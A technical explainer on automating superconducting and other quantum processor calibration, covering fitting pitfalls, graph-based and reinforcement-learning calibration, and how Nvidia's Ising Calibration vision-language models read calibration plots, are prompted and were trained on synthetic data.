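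If the fit passes, the script stores half the fitted period as the new π pulse strength. If the fit fails, the script can repeat the scan with a wider range or more repetitions, or stop and alert an engineer. The old value stays in place until a fit passes.

Even the error bars can distort the fit. If all 1,000 repetitions give the same answer, the formula above gives an error bar of zero, and that point gets unlimited weight. Qiskit's *Release Notes* describe a similar bug, in which the curve followed a few points with tiny error bars too closely. The software has capped the weights since version 0.5.4.

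### Calibration as a graph

A script that reruns every experiment from the beginning wastes hours when only one value has drifted. *Physical qubit calibration on a directed acyclic graph* (Kelly, O'Malley and colleagues, 2018) describes Optimus, Google's solution to this problem. Each calibration is a node in a graph, and arrows link it to the calibrations whose results it needs. "Acyclic" means that the arrows never form a loop. Each node has a tolerance, which is how accurate its value must be, and a timeout, which is how long the value normally stays good.

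Optimus can do three things with a node, at very different costs:

- A state check takes no data. The node passes if it has passed a measurement within its timeout, has no unresolved failure, and depends only on nodes that also pass and have not changed since.
- A data check measures a few points and compares them with the expected curve. The points may match it, have the right shape but be shifted, or look like noise. Noise suggests that an earlier calibration is wrong.
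- A full calibration runs the whole scan and fit. Only this step changes a setting.

A small example has four nodes: readout, qubit frequency, π pulse strength and DRAG. The frequency needs a working readout, the pulse strength needs the right frequency, and DRAG needs both the frequency and the pulse strength. The frequency has a timeout of one hour, the others of a day. Two hours after the last calibration the frequency has drifted, and a user asks for a good DRAG pulse. Optimus works forward from the readout:

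| Node | State check | Data check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | passes | not needed | none |
| Qubit frequency | fails, timeout expired | right shape, but shifted | full calibration, new value stored |
| π pulse strength | fails, frequency has changed | matches | keeps old value |
| DRAG | fails, frequency has changed | matches | keeps old value |

If a data check takes 10 seconds and a full calibration takes two minutes, the repair takes two and a half minutes, whereas recalibrating all four nodes would take eight minutes.

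Now suppose the readout has drifted instead, well before its timeout. It still passes the state check, so Optimus starts with the frequency as before, but this time the data check returns noise. Optimus stops relying on its records and takes data on the readout, which it finds out of tolerance. It recalibrates the readout, then the frequency, and continues up the graph. If the readout had been within tolerance, Optimus would have raised an error, because either the device was misbehaving or the graph was missing a dependency.

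In practice, calibrations depend on each other in loops. A good pulse needs the right frequency, but measuring the frequency precisely requires a reasonable pulse. Kelly and colleagues break the loop by splitting each calibration into coarse and fine versions. They calibrate the pulse coarsely, then the frequency finely, then the pulse finely.

The graph stores what experienced physicists know about a device, so it differs between designs. *Tailored Quantum Device Calibration with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) simulates a small Optimus graph for a trapped-ion processor. In this graph, the gate depends on the drive frequency and the pulse time, which both depend on preparing the ion in state 0.

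Good timeouts require measurements of drift. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Rules for Parallel Calibration and Drift-Resilient Maintenance*, tracked part of a 66-qubit superconducting processor for about two days. They allowed an error of 0.1% for single-qubit gates and 1% for CZ gates, then calculated how much of that allowance each parameter's drift uses up in an hour. The coupling strength during a CZ gate used 6.8% and the qubit frequency 3.9%, but the π pulse strength used only 0.03%. If the drift is a random walk, the frequency would use up its allowance in roughly a day, while the pulse strength could last for months. Wu and colleagues use these figures only to rank the parameters by priority. They leave the calibration intervals to the operator and expect the ranking to differ on other processors.

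### Qiskit Experiments and Qibocal

Qiskit Experiments used to offer a full set of open calibration routines, including qubit spectroscopy, Rabi and DRAG, and a store for the resulting pulse settings. According to Qiskit's *Release Notes*, version 0.9.0 of Qiskit Experiments removed all of these because Qiskit 2.0, which it is built on, no longer lets users define pulses. It still fits curves and measures gate quality, but laboratories can't use it to tune pulses.

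Qibocal works at the level of pulses, on processors that laboratories run themselves. *Towards an open-source framework to perform quantum calibration and characterization* (Pasquale, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2023) describes its first release. The user lists the qubits and experiments in a file called a runcard. One command then runs the experiments in order, passes each new value to the next experiment, and produces a report with plots. Another command combines several reports to track drift. Qibocal can also update the plot and the fit while data are still coming in, so a physicist can stop a failing scan early.

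That release covered single-qubit experiments, and its developers had used it on chips with up to five tunable transmons. It followed a fixed sequence, but Pasquale and colleagues planned to make the automation more flexible.

### How long scripted calibration takes

The published run times are the operators' and developers' own figures, and they cover different amounts of work. For Google's 53-qubit Sycamore processor, the *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* gives about 36 hours for bring-up after the first cooldown and 4 hours a day for maintenance. The figures date from 2019, and Google expected to improve on them considerably.

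*Surface-code Superconducting Quantum Processors* (2025) reports that a script calibrated the single-qubit gates of a 17-qubit device in about 70 minutes, or 4 minutes per qubit, when the approximate qubit frequencies were already known. The developers later split the qubits into two groups and calibrated all the qubits in each group at the same time. At 4 minutes per group, that would take about 8 minutes.

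The longest record of unattended operation comes from a 20-qubit IQM machine at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, which ran for more than 100 days without anyone intervening in the calibration. Mansfield, Echavarria and colleagues (2025), who include staff of both IQM and the centre, describe the system in *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources*. A full recalibration takes 100 minutes. A quick one takes 40 but generally leaves the machine performing less well. The centre decides when to run them, using regular test programs that show when the machine needs one.

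These were recalibrations of a working machine. After a serious cooling failure, the processor needs a full calibration, but it first takes two to five days to cool down again, so faster calibration would do little to shorten the outage.

Wu and colleagues put the single-qubit measurements on their processor at up to 30 minutes per qubit, which would mean about 50 hours for 100 qubits in series. Measuring many qubits at once helped, but only up to a point. The time per task followed

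$$U(N) = b + \frac{T_{\text{seq}} - b}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks in a group, $T_{\text{seq}}$ is the time for one task alone, and $b$ is the part that the system can't share between tasks, such as preparing pulses, moving data and fitting curves. For a frequency scan $b$ was 1.86 seconds, and for a DRAG scan 4.66 seconds. The greatest possible speed-up was about 29 times for single-qubit calibrations and 20 times for two-qubit ones. Past that point, faster electronics and software would help more than larger groups.

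Interference sets another limit. Wu and colleagues could drive every qubit on the chip at once with little loss of accuracy, but simultaneous CZ gates had to be spaced apart. When the active couplers were two steps apart on the chip, the average error due to imperfect control was 0.91%, compared with 0.54% for gates calibrated alone. At four steps it was 0.61%, so they adopted that spacing.

### Choosing frequencies with the Snake optimiser

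Some settings can't be calibrated one at a time because a good choice for one qubit may be a bad one for its neighbour. The main example is the frequencies at which gates run. A large grid of $N$ qubits has about $3N$ of them, one for each qubit and one for each neighbouring pair. With $k$ options for each frequency, there are about $k^{3N}$ combinations, or about $10^{318}$ for 53 qubits and 100 options.

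Google's Snake optimiser breaks the problem into pieces. *The Snake Optimizer for Learning Quantum Processor Control Parameters* (2020) represents the qubits as the nodes of a graph and pairs of qubits as its edges. Snake starts with one piece, finds the frequencies there that give the lowest estimated error, and fixes them. It then moves on to a neighbouring piece, where the frequencies already fixed constrain its choices, and continues until every frequency is set.

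The user sets the size of the pieces. Small pieces can be solved quickly but with little regard for later ones, while large pieces come closer to solving the whole problem at once. *Optimizing quantum gates towards the scale of logical qubits* (2023) explains that the difficulty of each piece doesn't grow with the processor. However, because it works in pieces, Snake isn't expected to find the best possible combination. It also chooses only the frequencies for the gates, so the pulses still need to be calibrated at those frequencies.

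### Recalibrating while error correction runs

All of these methods interrupt the computer's work, which is a serious problem for error-corrected calculations that may need to run for days or months. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Sivak, Morvan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the error-correction measurements themselves for calibration. A disagreement between measurements that should match, called a detection event, shows that an error has occurred nearby. A badly tuned gate causes more detection events.

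Their program uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a reward. In each round it draws 40 sets of control settings at random near its current best guess, and runs about 100,000 cycles of error correction with each. Sets that cause fewer detection events earn a higher reward, and the program moves its best guess towards them. It doesn't need an assumed curve or a separate experiment for each parameter.

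Sivak and colleagues reward fewer detection events rather than fewer logical errors, the errors that remain after correction. Logical errors are too rare to count quickly and cannot be observed during a real calculation. A small percentage change in detection events changes the logical error rate by about $(d+1)/2$ times that percentage, where $d$ is the code's distance, a measure of its size. At distance 5, reducing detection events by about 7% therefore reduces logical errors by about 20%.

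Each detection event also depends only on nearby gates. In one experiment with 1,582 parameters, each type of event was linked to an average of 302 parameters. The program ignores the rest when it learns from that event. In simulations with up to 38,670 parameters, the number of rounds it needed did not grow with the size of the processor.

On Google's Willow processors, the method lowered the logical error rate by about 20% after experts had already tuned the machine by conventional means. In the largest experiment, it adjusted 2,657 parameters. In another, the researchers deliberately made some of 924 parameters drift. Compared with fixed settings, the method reduced logical errors by 24% on average and made the logical error rate 2.4 times as stable. Adjusting the decoder as well raised these figures to 31% and 3.5 times.

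However, the program took about 130 rounds to respond to a sudden change. Each round lasted 1 to 10 minutes, so the response took between 2 and 22 hours. The error-correction cycles alone would take about 4 seconds per round, so better electronics could in principle cut the response to about 9 minutes. Sivak and colleagues also restarted the stored quantum state after every short run. They have tested adjustments during one long calculation only in simulation. In such a calculation, most of the trial settings would be slightly worse than the best guess and would add errors.

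Each fine-tuning run still followed several days of ordinary calibration, in which experts dealt with cases that were hard to automate. The method recovered good performance in a separate test after the researchers had scrambled the settings, so it may eventually take over more of this earlier work. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) extends the approach to about 5,000 parameters. It trains on four error-correction circuits so that the settings don't suit one at the expense of the others.

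Programmable chips in the control electronics can track faster changes in individual parameters, without the delay of going through a separate computer. Wu and colleagues note that this kind of feedback has reached millisecond timescales on superconducting qubits. *Millisecond-Scale Calibration and Benchmarking of Superconducting Qubits* (2026) describes a recent example.

### When a good fit gives a wrong number

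For routine measurements, few methods work better than a script. It can run at night, applies the same rule to every qubit, and gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data. It is also more precise than reading a plot by eye. With 100 points over 10 microseconds and 200 repetitions per point, a fit can determine the frequency of a clean Ramsey fringe to about 1 kHz. Counting the oscillations on the plot to the nearest tenth would leave an uncertainty of about 10 kHz.

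The weakness is the assumed curve. If it is wrong, the fit "fails silently", as Cao and colleagues put it.

This can happen in a Ramsey measurement. A qubit with a true coherence time of 100 microseconds might jump between two frequencies 50 kHz apart and spend half its time at each. The two frequencies produce fringes that start in step and cancel after 10 microseconds. If the scan stops there, the plot shows a wave that shrinks smoothly to nothing, as it would for a qubit with a short coherence time. A script that fits a single decaying cosine with an adjustable decay shape will report a coherence time between 7 and 8 microseconds.

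With 200 repetitions per point, R-squared is about 0.98 and the reduced chi-squared about 1.1, so both pass easily. The frequency looks fine too, but it lies midway between the two real ones, so the drive is always 25 kHz off. An engineer who trusts the result may spend days trying to explain a short coherence time that the qubit doesn't have.

Scripts can use several defences, the simplest of which is to take more data. With 10,000 repetitions per point, the error bars are seven times smaller and the same curve fails the chi-squared test. R-squared rises slightly because there is less noise, which makes it even less useful as a test.

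A script can also test whether the residuals, the differences between the points and the curve, scatter at random. In this example, the fitted curve still oscillates at the end of the scan, where the data have gone flat, so the residuals form a small wave. A test for runs of neighbouring points on the same side of the curve can detect this if the points are close enough together. Qiskit has an option to plot the residuals, according to its *release notes*, but a person still has to inspect the plot.

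Another option is to fit two curves and compare them. A curve with more parameters nearly always fits better, so the comparison has to include a penalty. For data with known error bars, two standard scores are

$$\text{AIC} = \chi^2 + 2p, \qquad \text{BIC} = \chi^2 + p\ln N$$

and the lower score wins. These are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, and Qiskit reports both with each fit. Given enough data, they would favour two frequencies over one in the Ramsey example. They can only rank the curves that the programmer supplied, though, and one of those will win even if all of them are wrong.

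Some errors don't show up in the fit. For example, a Rabi scan with too few points per oscillation can pass all of these tests. A script can catch this by repeating the scan with a different spacing, or by checking the result against a range of sensible values. Kelly and colleagues allow each node to include checks for values that contradict each other. The software that Xu and colleagues gave their agent also checks each experiment, looking for weak peaks, Rabi scans with too few points, and Ramsey corrections that grow instead of shrinking. It can then accept the result, retry, skip the qubit or return to an earlier step.

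Someone has to think of each check, write it and choose its limits. Limits that are too narrow reject good but unusual qubits, and ones that are too wide let errors through. *Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing* (2024) points out that scientists also still have to adapt scripts to each hardware setup. Cao and colleagues argue that a vision-language model trained on many kinds of failed plot could catch problems that no single fitted curve accounts for. They propose using it alongside fitting, which would still supply the precise numbers.

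## Giving the model a plot and reading its answer

A request to Ising Calibration contains a text prompt and one or more plots as PNG or JPEG images, and the model returns text. Requests use the format that OpenAI uses for its own models. Many other companies have adopted it, so software written for a different vision-language model usually needs only a new address and model name.

The prompt has to give context that the plot doesn't show. For example, a flat row of points means failure in a Rabi scan, where the signal should oscillate, but success in the test that repeats a π pulse to check its strength. Cao and colleagues therefore begin the prompts for five of the six questions in QCalEval with a short background text that explains what the experiment measures, what a good result looks like, and which labels the model may choose from.

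A user can also write more freely. In Nvidia's sample request about a resonator scan, the user asks how many dips are visible and at what frequencies, whether the signal is good enough to trust them, and whether to go on to setting up the readout. This suits a physicist who will read the reply, but a program needs fixed labels because it can't easily act on "the signal looks fairly good". Conductor Quantum's *NVIDIA Ising Calibration* documents a service, now deprecated, that ran version 1 and made the prompt optional. Without a prompt, the model has to infer the experiment from the plot's labels and shape alone.

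### From pixels to words

The model's vision encoder first converts the plot into image tokens, which are lists of numbers that play the same role as the tokens for fragments of words. Version 1 is set to divide the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and merge them in groups of four, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. A plot of 1,024 by 640 pixels becomes 32 × 20 = 640 tokens. The software enlarges images with fewer than about 65,000 pixels and shrinks those with more than about 16.8 million.

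The language model then processes the image tokens together with the tokens of the prompt. In each of its many layers, tokens exchange information, so a question about where two lines cross can draw on the part of the image where they meet. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, which the software turns into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

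The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next until the answer is complete. $T$ is the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely token.

This setting matters when a plot is ambiguous. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "SUCCESS" a 70% chance and "NO_SIGNAL" 30%. A laboratory that sends the same plot ten times will get "NO_SIGNAL" about three times. At 0.2, the chance of "NO_SIGNAL" falls to 1.4%. The lower temperature makes the model's answers more consistent, but no more likely to be right. Nvidia suggests a temperature of 0.2 on the model card for version 1.5, *ising-calibration-1.5-31b* (2026). Its sample code for the same version sets the temperature to 1, so anyone who copies the code into a calibration program should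 change it. Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. Cao and colleagues found that models they reached over the internet sometimes varied their wording from run to run.

### A mixture of experts and a dense model

Both versions follow this path from image to text, but their language models differ. In version 1, the mixture of experts based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from the Chinese company Alibaba, a small network called a router selects the eight sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The output is a weighted sum:

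$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen 8}} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it. The router chooses experts again in each layer. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because training determines how the experts divide the work, and the division rarely matches human categories such as Rabi scans and Ramsey fringes.

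For each token, the model uses 8 of its 256 experts, or about 3%, but about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters, or 9%. The second share is higher because every token also passes through shared parts of the model, such as those that exchange information between tokens.

Version 1.5, based on Google's dense Gemma 4 31B, is slower than version 1 for a single user on the same hardware. To produce each token, the processor has to read all the active parameters from memory. At two bytes per parameter when uncompressed, that is about 6 GB for version 1 and 63 GB for version 1.5. On a graphics processor that reads 3,000 GB per second, a 300-token answer would take at least 0.6 seconds with version 1 and about 6 seconds with version 1.5.

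The mixture of experts doesn't save memory, however. The router may select any expert for the next token, so all 35 billion parameters, about 70 GB, have to be loaded. Nvidia tested version 1 on two graphics cards with 48 GB each.

### Six questions about each plot

Both model cards list the same six kinds of analysis, which are also the six questions in QCalEval. They follow the order a physicist would work in, from looking at the plot to deciding what to do. Some answers are in JSON, a text format with named fields that other software can read.

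| Question | What the user asks | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | What does the plot show? | JSON with the plot type, axes and main features |
| 2. Outcome | How did the experiment go overall? | One of four labels, the same for every experiment |
| 3. Significance | What does the pattern mean, was the scan adequate, and what comes next? | Free text |
| 4. Fit reliability | Can the fitted curve be trusted? | Reliable, Unreliable or No fit |
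| 5. Parameters | What are the physical values? | JSON with fields specific to the experiment |
| 6. Diagnosis | Which particular result or fault is this? | A status code specific to the experiment, with a new scan range or action if needed |

Nvidia's test scripts send each question separately, with the plot attached but without the earlier answers. A mistake in one answer therefore can't influence the next, but the answers can contradict each other. A user who wants a single assessment can put several questions in one prompt, as in the resonator example.

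A successful DRAG calibration illustrates all six. In this experiment, the point where two fitted lines cross gives the size of the pulse correction. Cao and colleagues give the prompts for the experiment and, as an example of extracted parameters, the values for a clear crossing. The description and analysis below are illustrations written to match those values.

The first prompt asks only for a description of the figure and lists the required fields. A correct answer could be:

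```json
{
  "plot_type": "scatter",
  "x_axis": {"label": "1/alpha", "scale": "linear", "range": [-0.02, 0.02]},
  "y_axis": {"label": "Signal", "scale": "linear", "range": [0, 1]},
  "main_features": "Two sets of points with fitted lines of opposite slope that cross left of centre"
}
```

The other five prompts start with the background text, which describes the experiment as a DRAG calibration that sweeps 1/alpha, the setting for the size of the correction, to minimise leakage out of the two working states. According to the text, a successful result has the crossing "clearly observable in the sweep window".

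For the outcome, the options are "Expected behavior", "Suboptimal parameters", "Anomalous behavior" and "Apparatus issue". The correct choice here is "Expected behavior".

The third prompt covers what the position of the crossing and the slopes indicate, whether the sweep captures the crossing, and which calibration step follows. A good answer would be that the lines have clearly different slopes and cross well inside the window, so the range is wide enough, and that the next step is to set 1/alpha to the value at the crossing and move on to the final adjustment of the pulse strength.

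The fit is "Reliable" because both lines follow their points. "No fit" is for plots that show only raw data. These plots need a different response from those with a bad fit, because somebody has to run the fit before it can be judged.

For the parameters, the prompt names two fields, a number and a true-or-false value:

```json
{"optimal_alpha_inv": -0.005, "intersection_clear": true}
```

If the plot showed only scatter, the correct entry in the first field would be "Unreliable" instead of a number. A program that reads this field has to accept both.

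The final prompt lists the status codes SUCCESS, NO_SIGNAL and OPTIMAL_NOT_CENTERED, and the answer is SUCCESS. The status code overlaps with the outcome label from the second question. The four outcome labels are the same for every experiment, so a laboratory can use them to count results across a whole processor, while the status code is specific enough for a program to act on. For example, a program that receives OPTIMAL_NOT_CENTERED should shift the sweep and repeat it, preferably over a range that the model suggests.

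The model's reply may not follow the JSON layout requested in the prompt. Nvidia describes the output as "structured technical text", but the card for version 1.5 lists "structured output", a feature that forces a model to follow a given layout, as not supported. The program that receives the reply therefore has to check that the JSON is valid, that every field is present and that the status code is on the list, and resend the request if any check fails.

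A reply in the right form can still be wrong. Both model cards warn that the model may misclassify rare or ambiguous results, and they advise expert validation. They also rate it weaker at extracting parameters and explaining significance than at judging fits.

### With and without example plots

The DRAG prompts above are zero-shot, meaning they describe a good result but include no example plots. With in-context learning, the user adds labelled plots from earlier runs to the prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, so the user has to send the examples again with every request.

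For a diagnosis, Cao and colleagues build the prompt in this order:

1. The background text for the experiment.
2. One example plot for each kind of result, followed by its status code and a suggested scan range.
3. The new plot, with a request to classify it.

QCalEval has five kinds of DRAG result, one success and four failures, so the model receives five examples and the new plot. At 640 tokens per plot, the six images take up 3,840 tokens. Nvidia (2026) gives version 1 a context limit of 262,144 tokens, and version 1.5 has the same limit, so the images fit easily. Relating the new plot to several examples is harder than fitting them in the context, and version 1 did it poorly. Nvidia presents better use of examples as the main advance in version 1.5.

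Prompts about significance have the same structure, but each example is followed by an expert's written analysis instead of a status code. Parameter extraction uses one example, mainly to show which values to read and how to write them down. In QCalEval, this example always shows the same kind of result as the new plot, so a laboratory would have to diagnose its plot before it could choose an example the same way. Cao and colleagues don't use examples for the other three questions, whose prompts already specify the form of the answer tightly.

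The choice between the two modes depends partly on the job. During the bring-up of a new design, a laboratory may have no labelled plots of its own, in which case it has to start zero-shot. When it later retunes the same processor, it can take examples from its records, drawn by the same software and with the same axes as the new plot, though somebody still has to select and label them. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefit of example images was fragile and depended heavily on how the prompt was put together.

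Nvidia recommends these settings on the two model cards:

| | Ising Calibration 1 | Ising Calibration 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 0.2 |
| Longest answer, zero-shot | 16,384 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Longest answer, in-context | 16,384 tokens | 32,767 tokens |

These limits are generous, since most of the answers above would need fewer than 300 tokens. Too low a limit cuts off the reply, and a program can't parse an incomplete JSON object. Conductor Quantum's example sets a limit of 256 tokens, which is enough for a π pulse duration but could cut off a full analysis.

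### Why use an image instead of the numbers?

The model receives a picture of the plot, even though the software that draws it already has the measured values. Cao and colleagues argue that plots are the one form in which every laboratory's results end up. The underlying files differ in format, units, variable names and axis order, so a model that read them directly would need an adapter for each control system. A plot includes its own labels, and laboratories already produce one for nearly every experiment.

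For large measurements, an image also takes far fewer tokens than text. A flux map with 200 currents and 200 frequencies contains 40,000 values. At about four tokens per value, the map would take 160,000 tokens as text, more than half of the context limit, but only 640 as an image. Small measurements can take fewer tokens as text. A Rabi scan with 51 points has 102 numbers, which would take about 400 tokens.

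The plot can also show the data and the fitted curve together, so the model can check the fit against the data, as a physicist does. An expert who doubts the model's answer can look at the same plot.

The main drawback is lost precision. Suppose the area inside the axes of the DRAG plot is 800 pixels wide and covers 1/alpha from −0.02 to 0.02. Each pixel is then 0.00005 wide, and misjudging the crossing by 10 pixels changes the result by 0.0005, a tenth of the value. Software that fits the original numbers doesn't have this limit. If the software prints its result on the plot, the model can copy the exact figure, but if the fit is bad, the model may copy a wrong one.

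Narrow features can nearly disappear from a plot. At the same width, each pixel of a 1 GHz resonator scan covers 1.25 MHz, so a dip 2 MHz wide spans less than two pixels. If the scan took a point every 0.1 MHz, the data would contain about 20 points across the dip, but the plot would show them as a thin spike. The user can send a second plot that covers only 20 MHz around the dip, so that the dip is 80 pixels wide.

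How software draws a plot can also change what it appears to show. Many plotting programs stretch the vertical axis to fit the data, so random noise of 1% fills the frame just as a full Rabi oscillation would, and only the axis numbers distinguish them. In a flux map, one very bright point can stretch the colour scale until the qubit's arch fades into the background. In a readout plot with thousands of solid dots, two dense clouds and the thin scatter between them can merge into one blob.

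Both model cards list the lack of raw data as a risk. The model has no access to measurements or experiment details that aren't in the plot or the prompt. For example, it can't tell whether each point is an average of 200 repetitions or 10,000 unless the plot has error bars or the prompt gives the number. A laboratory can avoid many of these problems by using a standard plot format for each experiment, with fixed axis limits, large labels, visible error bars and a fitted curve in a contrasting colour.

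## How the two versions were trained and how a laboratory can adapt them

Nvidia taught both versions to read calibration plots through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of a general-purpose model on questions with correct answers. The training software gives the model a plot and a prompt, then checks how likely the model was to produce the correct answer. The usual measure of error is

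$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p_k$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the correct answer and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gave to token $k$. A token that the model rated 20% likely adds 1.61 to the sum, and one that it rated 90% likely adds only 0.11. The software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce $L$, then moves on to the next batch of questions.

Training the model takes thousands of plots with known answers. Laboratories have plenty of plots, but fewer are carefully labeled, and some faults are too rare to provide many examples. Nvidia therefore trained the model on simulated plots.

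### From a partner's plot to a training question

Cao and colleagues produced the training data in three steps:

1. They studied real plots from partner laboratories and wrote simulators for each experiment family, which is one kind of experiment in QCalEval. The simulators imitate both the physics and the layout of the plots, and they produce failures as well as successes.
2. They stored each simulated plot with its label and the parameters that produced it.
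3. A large language model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, rewrote this record as expert-style answers to the six questions.

A $T_1$ scan that stops too early is one of the failures in QCalEval. In a hypothetical case, a simulator might set $T_1$ to 80 microseconds and end the scan after 16, when the signal has fallen by only 18%. It adds noise, draws the points and a fitted curve in a partner's style, and records the settings and the label. From this record, the language model writes that the signal is still falling at the end of the scan, that the fit is unreliable, and that the next scan should be several times longer. The answer for $T_1$ should be "Unreliable" rather than 80 microseconds, because nobody could read the true value from the plot.

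Nobody needs to label the plots by hand because the simulator already has the right answer for each one. Nvidia states on the model card for version 1 that the training data contain no human annotations. Physicists use their judgement earlier, when they decide which failures to simulate and what each should look like.

The language model in the third step works from the record rather than the plot. This helps because the model is mediocre at reading calibration plots, with an average score of 58.6 out of 100 on QCalEval. But if its answers mentioned something in the record that the plot doesn't show, the model in training would learn to guess.

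Simulation also limits what the model can learn. For example, if a simulator adds independent noise to every point, its plots will never show the slow wobble that a warming amplifier can cause. Simulated plots also leave out any fault that nobody thought to simulate.

For version 1, this process produced 48,700 zero-shot questions. If Nvidia asked all six questions once about each plot, it used about 8,100 plots, or roughly 90 for each of the 87 kinds of result in QCalEval. Cao and colleagues then reused the simulated images to build another 23,800 questions with labelled example plots in the prompt, for a total of 72,500.

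### Real processor data and synthetic images

Nvidia wrote in its launch post that version 1 is "built on real QPU data" and repeated the phrase in July for version 1.5. However, both model cards list the training data and their labels as synthetic.

The two descriptions are compatible if "built on" means that real plots guided the simulators. Both posts also include the more careful statement that the model was "trained on data generated from" what partners had provided. Cao and colleagues state that version 1 trained only on synthetic images, and Nvidia says it generated the data for version 1.5 synthetically in-house, so neither version learned directly from a partner's plots.

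The posts also name trapped ions and quantum dots among the hardware types behind the training data. But version 1 trained on the 22 experiment families in QCalEval, and Cao and colleagues list none of these under either type. They list 15 under superconducting qubits, six under neutral atoms and one under electrons on helium. Partners with other hardware may have contributed in ways this list doesn't show, but a laboratory that uses trapped ions can't assume that the training covered its experiments.

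### Five training recipes on a smaller model

To decide how to train version 1, Cao and colleagues compared five recipes on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from the same series as version 1's base. They trained it on nine experiment families and tested it on others. This is a stricter test than withholding random plots, because a withheld simulated Rabi plot can be nearly identical to one used in training.

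The training set had 25,800 zero-shot questions and 12,900 with example plots. Two recipes used only one of these sets, and a third mixed them together. The other two used both sets in sequence, in opposite orders. All scores are out of 100:

| Training | Average of six questions, zero-shot | Diagnosis, zero-shot | Free-text analysis, with examples | Parameters, with examples | Diagnosis, with examples |
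|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 61.1 | 27.1 | 76.0 | 37.3 |
| Zero-shot only | 61.6 | 70.6 | 23.3 | 76.7 | 42.1 |
| Examples only | 55.6 | 57.1 | 23.9 | 84.3 | 32.5 |
| Mixed | 58.2 | 62.7 | 17.6 | 70.2 | 38.9 |
| Examples, then zero-shot | 62.2 | 65.9 | 24.1 | 77.4 | 38.1 |
| Zero-shot, then examples | 61.4 | 60.3 | 16.3 | 67.8 | 36.5 |

Every recipe raised the zero-shot average, so some of what the model learned carried over to unfamiliar experiments. Zero-shot training alone improved diagnosis the most, from 61.1% to 70.6%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 126 cases, which would mean 89 correct diagnoses instead of 77.

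More than half of the best recipe's gain in average score came from judging fits, where the score rose from 28.6 to 58.7. Part of this improvement may come from learning the labels, since Cao and colleagues found that models that rarely answered "No fit" scored poorly. Training only on prompts with examples left the fit score unchanged at 28.6, as expected, because none of those prompts involve judging fits.

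Free-text analysis with examples got worse under all five recipes. Cao and colleagues suggest that it may need a different kind of training, such as reinforcement learning from expert feedback.

They chose the sequence that starts with examples and ends with zero-shot questions. Its zero-shot average is only 0.8 points higher than that of the reverse order, equivalent to about six answers out of 756. It is also only 0.6 points higher than that of zero-shot training alone, despite using 50% more training questions. The order made a bigger difference when the prompts contained examples. On those prompts, parameter extraction scored 77.4 with the chosen order and 67.8 with the reverse.

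Cao and colleagues suggest that the order matters because a model trained on zero-shot questions first may learn to use only the new plot, and later training with examples may not undo this. The poor results for the reverse order fit this hypothesis, but other results in the table fit it less well. Zero-shot training alone should make a model most likely to ignore examples, yet it slightly improved parameter extraction and diagnosis when examples were provided. Mixed training, which has no order, did almost as badly as the reverse sequence on free-text analysis. Swapping the labels on the example plots and checking whether the model's answer changes would test the hypothesis directly.

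The scores are also slightly inflated, because Cao and colleagues tried four learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the model, and reported only the best results. For each recipe, they picked the best score with examples and the best score without examples separately, so one row of the table may combine scores from two training runs.

### Training version 1 and version 1.5

For version 1, Cao and colleagues applied the chosen sequence to the 35-billion-parameter base model, training it first on the 23,800 questions with examples and then on the 48,700 zero-shot questions, with one pass through each set. With batches of 128 questions, this took only about 190 weight updates in the first phase and 380 in the second. They halved the learning rate for the second phase, from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, to preserve what the model had learned about using examples.

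Both phases left the vision encoder unchanged, so training affected only what the language model does with the image tokens.

The known change in version 1.5 is the base model, Gemma 4 31B, which was already good at using example plots before calibration training. Nvidia reports on the new model card that it used the same amount of training data (72,500 entries), the same split between the two kinds of question, and the same language model to write the zero-shot answers.

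The totals match, but the entries may not be identical. According to the card, Nvidia assembled the dataset for the 1.5 release, so it may have rebuilt some plots or answers. The card doesn't give the learning rates or the order of training, so it's unclear whether Nvidia kept the whole training procedure from version 1.

### Adding a laboratory's own plots to the prompt

A laboratory with different experiments or a different style of plot can adapt the model without training by putting its own labelled plots in the prompt. QCalEval has two to seven kinds of result per experiment family, so a laboratory with ten experiments might need about 50 plots, one for each kind of result. Free-text analysis also requires an expert's interpretation of each plot.

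When Cao and colleagues tested the original Gemma 4 31B on four experiment families, one example raised its diagnosis score from 49 to 69, and five raised it to 82. If a laboratory changes its plotting software or finds a new fault, it can replace or add an example the same day.

Version 1.5 is the better choice here because version 1 makes poor use of examples. Each example should show its fault clearly.

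### Fine-tuning on a laboratory's own data

Fine-tuning takes far more plots than putting examples in the prompt, but the model then doesn't need the examples with every request. Fine-tuning makes the most sense for an experiment that the laboratory runs constantly and that the model still gets wrong even with good examples in the prompt.

On its Ising product page, Nvidia tells users to fine-tune the models with their own data, but it doesn't appear to have published a recipe for fine-tuning Ising Calibration. In its launch post, Nvidia promised recipes for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the only recipe listed there is for compressing an Ising decoder. Nvidia mentioned fine-tuning again in its July post, which lists only a recipe for deploying the calibration agent.

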